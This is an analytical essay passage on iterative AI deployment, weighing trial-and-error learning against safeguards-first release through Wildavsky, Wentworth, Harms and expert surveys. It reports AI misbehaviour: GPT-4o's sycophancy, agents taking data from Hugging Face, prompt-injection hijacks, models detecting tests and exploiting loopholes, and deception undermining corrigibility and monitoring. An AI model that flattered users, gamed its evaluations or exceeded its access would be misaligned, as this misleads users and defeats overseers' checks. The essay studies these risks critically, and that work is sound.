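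He also considered why a company that believed in gradual change might hurry. One possible reason is that researchers learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones. A careful company might therefore race ahead now, build a lead of perhaps two years, and use that time to slow down just before AI becomes dangerous. Another is that a frightening but limited accident could persuade governments and laboratories to cooperate, which would be better five years before the real danger than five months before.

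Alexander doubted that the plan would work because rivals had repeatedly matched OpenAI's models within months, ending its supposed lead. The record since then supports him. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview's lead in hacking lasted about a month. Alexander also said that safety researchers he knew already had all the work they could handle with existing models. Other critics make the same point and add that a company can learn a lot without further releases, for example through interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

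The argument about accidents has held up better. The Hugging Face incident was frightening but fairly limited, and within weeks OpenAI paused some training. But the incident was neither planned nor a public release, and a policy that relies on accidents like this staying limited puts other people's computers at risk.

Releases can also shorten the gap for everybody. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the ChatGPT launch as a test of whether progress is continuous. In his view, the launch mattered most because it started a rush of users and money into AI. It also helped make it normal for companies to release models as soon as they are ready. If he is right, a company that releases a system to learn from it also leaves itself less time to learn.

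### Whether the next system is only a small step

In the calculation, every new system is another chance to apply old lessons. That depends on progress being continuous, which Mowshowitz disputes. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible cases in which something new suddenly became possible. He worries most about a future model that defeats existing safety methods just as its abilities make failure more dangerous. The two could easily coincide, because the same ability might cause both. For example, a model that can tell tests from real use makes the tests less reliable and is probably also more capable in general.

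An AI model's progress at hacking can look gradual to someone measuring single steps and sudden to the owner of a network it attacks. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, as in the AI Security Institute's simulation The Last Ones, and that it gets one attempt at each step, with the same chance of success every time. Raising that chance by nine points, from 90% to 99%, would raise its chance of taking over the network from about 3% (0.9³²) to about 72% (0.99³²).

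These numbers are only an illustration, since real models can retry. The pattern was similar on the institute's hardest network, though, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AI may still be improving gradually, with both models on a smooth curve of skill, but experience with one model can be a poor guide to the harm the next could do.

Mowshowitz nevertheless supports iterative deployment at present, with proper precautions. He thinks a company can be far more aggressive when offering a model as a service than when releasing its weights, because it has better options if something goes wrong. The ChatGPT case supports this, but a service offers less protection once the model can take actions. For example, shutting down OpenAI's agents did not retrieve the data they had taken from Hugging Face.

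### When trial and error is the safer course

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, made the best-known general defence of learning from mistakes. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he concluded that the accident did not disprove his thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. He developed the idea in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988).

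Wildavsky contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means preventing harm in advance, usually through central regulation. Resilience means letting many people try things, accepting small failures and getting better at recovering from them. He prefers resilience in most cases because nobody can foresee every danger, and because preventing a new technology also prevents the safety it might have brought. Banning a drug to avoid its side effects, for example, also withholds it from the people it would have cured. He therefore judges a policy by its net benefit rather than by whether it avoids all harm.

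According to the sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky accepts anticipation when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. If either kind of knowledge is missing, he wants more resilience. According to the publisher's summary of the book, Wildavsky also thinks society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

Applied to the cases, these conditions favour safeguards-first more often than someone would expect from a defender of trial and error:

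| Case | Could people predict the danger? | Did they know what to do? | Strategy that Wildavsky's conditions favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows by 2001 | Yes | Yes | Anticipation |
| SQL injection after 2004 | Yes | Yes | Anticipation |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Yes, staff had discussed it | Largely, they could have tested for it | Anticipation |
| OpenAI's unmonitored hacking tests | Yes, another model had just evaded restrictions | Yes, the monitoring already existed | Anticipation |
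| Prompt injection | Yes | Only in part | Resilience |
| GPT-2 in 2019 | Poorly | No | Resilience |

For prompt injection, resilience means assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what a hijacked model can do, as David C advises. Giving a vulnerable agent access to everything and waiting for complaints does not meet that standard. For GPT-2, the conditions favour careful trials, which is roughly what OpenAI carried out. Wildavsky also thought that people should "sample the unknown in small doses", whereas OpenAI updated ChatGPT for about 500 million weekly users in two days.

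Aaron Wildavsky supports trial and error with what he calls the rule of sacrifice, under which a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. Thousands of shops can learn from one shop's bad software. But he acknowledges that backups and competitors protect the whole only if the parts fail independently. The internet of 1988 came close to meeting this condition, because its variety of operating systems kept the Morris worm out of most machines.

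AI is moving away from that condition. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them. Even separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. In July 2026, four research teams hijacked four agents using the same underlying flaw, so the failures were not independent. A trial with a widely used model puts at risk the whole system that the rule of sacrifice was meant to protect.

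Short's main objection is about fairness. Wildavsky adds up society's benefits and harms but pays little attention to who gets which, and Short doubts that uncertain future benefits will reassure people affected by "the errors of others". Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police would probably share that doubt. Short also observes that many hazards are old ones revealed by better monitoring, much of it done by active governments. People can therefore find dangers by looking for them, without waiting for a new product to cause harm.

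Wildavsky would leave much of the rest to the courts. He liked the older form of American injury law, in which victims won compensation after the harm if they could show that someone was at fault. That would suit iterative deployment, since companies could try things and pay for their mistakes. Short replies that such law has done poorly at deterring injuries that appear late and at compensating people in proportion to the harm. The lawsuits over ChatGPT will test which of them is right about AI.

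### Failures that stay out of sight

Trial and error works only when people can see the errors. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, based his criticism on this point in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argues that humanity will probably survive if people can see the problems with AI and keep correcting them. The dangerous situations are therefore mostly those in which this process breaks down, and he thinks researchers should concentrate on them. Learning from use can still be worthwhile under this argument, but it will not help in the worst cases.

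Wentworth starts with the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon learn to make the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves while the customers' experience stays the same or gets worse. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they like, similarly fixes some problems and teaches the model to make the rest harder to see.

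The GPT-4o update closely resembles this example. Users rewarded answers that pleased them, and OpenAI's measurements improved as the model became worse. Bengio and colleagues warn that training too hard for human approval can make models sycophantic or deceptive. People noticed the problem because the flattery became absurd. The version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, but less obviously so, and it had been in use for weeks without a similar outcry. The Morris worm was similarly conspicuous because a programming mistake made it overload machines. People caught both failures because they were obvious, which should make us less confident that they would catch subtle ones.

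Wentworth's other examples concern people who do not know what to look for:

- **A fusion generator:** Someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage, and it works. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design could easily become a bomb, so ordinary testing never raises the question.
- **Gunpowder:** A medieval lord watches an enemy mix strange powders. One adviser says that the mixture will explode and another that it gives visions, and the lord knows too little to judge between them.
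- **Leaded petrol:** Lead made engines run more smoothly, and the damage to people took decades of large-scale use to show.

The cases support the petrol example to some extent, since emotional dependence on a chatbot could also build up slowly among people who report being satisfied. The fusion example describes a real limit of testing, although OpenAI's simulated deployments include a search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. The example of the lord does not yet describe AI security well, because when Mythos Preview reports a flaw, an expert can reproduce it or, as the maintainer of curl often did, reject it. The example would start to apply if models made claims that no expert could check.

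One objection to Wentworth is that organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He answers that humanity survived only because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. That is a fair reply about extinction, but it also implies that societies can live with many smaller hidden failures.

Another reply is that developers can still learn beforehand, even if they have to succeed on the first attempt that could be catastrophic. They can build small models with deliberate faults, test ways of detecting those faults, and try to control models that may be hostile. There may also be a series of increasingly dangerous attempts rather than a single critical one. On this view, the difficulty lies less in the science than in getting companies to act, because nothing forces a company to solve a problem it has seen only in an experiment.

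Max Harms took up the question in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagined a system about as capable as a thousand very clever people, run by an extremely careful team that monitors its reasoning and sets traps for it. The team tries to make it fully corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. Harms estimated a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability would ruin the effort, a 50% chance that deception would, and a 70% chance that confusion about the goal would. If these are independent, the chance of success is

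0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

He said he was thinking out loud when he gave the numbers. By those numbers, the two men differ little in practice. Both expect the attempt to fail, though they disagree about whether anyone can know this in advance.

Wentworth responded that training can reward a model for appearing to search its own mind for bad intentions, but not for actually doing it. He added that people who try to measure something hidden through something visible usually measure the wrong thing. Fields make progress when they avoid this problem, for example because enough customers can recognise a bad product. Whether users can recognise a failure explains much of the difference between the cases. Administrators knew when their machines had crashed, and many users could tell that ChatGPT was flattering them, but no customer can tell whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

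### Lessons that nobody chose

AI models can learn from use without anyone deciding what they should learn. People post the AI answers they like on the web, developers collect web text, and the next model trains on it. Corrêa, Gelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, studied what happens when this cycle repeats.

Researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3 4B, 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three families: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers and pushing boxes around a warehouse. A program discarded the wrong answers, standing in for users who share only what works. When a puzzle had several right answers, the researchers kept the shortest plan. They trained the next version of the model on the remaining answers and repeated the process. After five rounds, the model solved 196% more block and box puzzles and 401% more rover puzzles than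 at the start. It also found longer plans than the original could, so it had learned more than how to format its answers.

Corrêa and colleagues proved that training a model on the AI answers people choose to share is a form of reinforcement learning. In its basic form, reinforcement learning raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward. If kept answers get a reward of 1 and discarded answers get 0, the discarded answers have no effect, and the update has the same direction as ordinary training on the kept ones. Users who choose what to share are therefore setting a reward that nobody wrote down or checked. That reward could conflict with the ones developers design for safety, and a bias in what people share could grow from one model to the next.

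The experiment used a small model and puzzles with clear right answers, measured progress on the same puzzles that supplied the training data, and did not test safety. Real developers also filter the data they collect. Even so, the result complicates OpenAI's claim that lessons from one system make the next one safer. In April 2025 OpenAI chose to train on users' ratings and could remove that signal when it went wrong. A preference that millions of people had unintentionally built into the web would be much harder to find and remove.

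### What experts say about staged release

Most of this theory concerns trial and error in general, but Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts about staged release. They invited 303 specialists in fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure, biological and nuclear risks, and discrimination, and 76 completed the survey in August 2024. The experts judged 27 measures, assuming that the law required each one and a competent regulator oversaw it.

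For staged release, the survey described a developer that starts with few users and applications, and widens access as monitoring makes it more confident. The developer would have to go through these stages before publishing a model's weights. Supporters said this would reveal unexpected risks on a small scale and leave time to adjust the safeguards, and they noted that other industries do the same. Critics raised several objections:

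- Some risks appear only with many or more varied users.
- Malicious people can wait for the full release.
- The measure achieves less if the developer will publish the weights anyway.
- Early access favours whoever receives it.
- A quiet early stage may create false confidence.

GPT-2 illustrates the last objection, since nine months without visible misuse provided little evidence about governments that could use the model in secret. The objection about scale is weaker for a product as widely used as ChatGPT, because an early stage can include enough people to reveal all but the rarest harms.

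Staged release was not among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommended as priorities. The experts they surveyed thought more highly of reporting incidents and sharing security information, which 70% to 91% considered effective, depending on the risk. For measures taken before release, the range was 62% to 87% for independent audits and 70% to 86% for risk assessments. These experts valued learning from failures, but preferred that companies share what they learn and that outsiders check the model before the public gets it. Only 8% of respondents came from industry, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. The experts were also judging how well the measures would work under a good regulator, which most countries do not have.

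Bengio and colleagues make no recommendations, but their evidence supports arguments both for and against iterative deployment. They list staged release and access through an API among the ways to keep more options open if a model causes unexpected harm. They also write that problems are difficult to fix after release because repairs disrupt the people who depend on the system. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in one day, but ChatGPT's users didn't have to do anything to return to the older version. A hospital or bank that has built its software around a model may have to test everything again when the model changes.

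Testing before release has also become less reliable, as models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a companion report on agents, which warns that their behaviour in use is hard to predict from tests alone. This supports OpenAI's view that laboratory testing cannot reveal everything, and it equally supports keeping an agent's early uses small and closely watched.

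Governments face the same timing problem as developers, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Major laws usually take years, but the best AI systems improve from month to month. If a law takes two years and a stronger system arrives every 60 days, about 12 will appear before the law passes.
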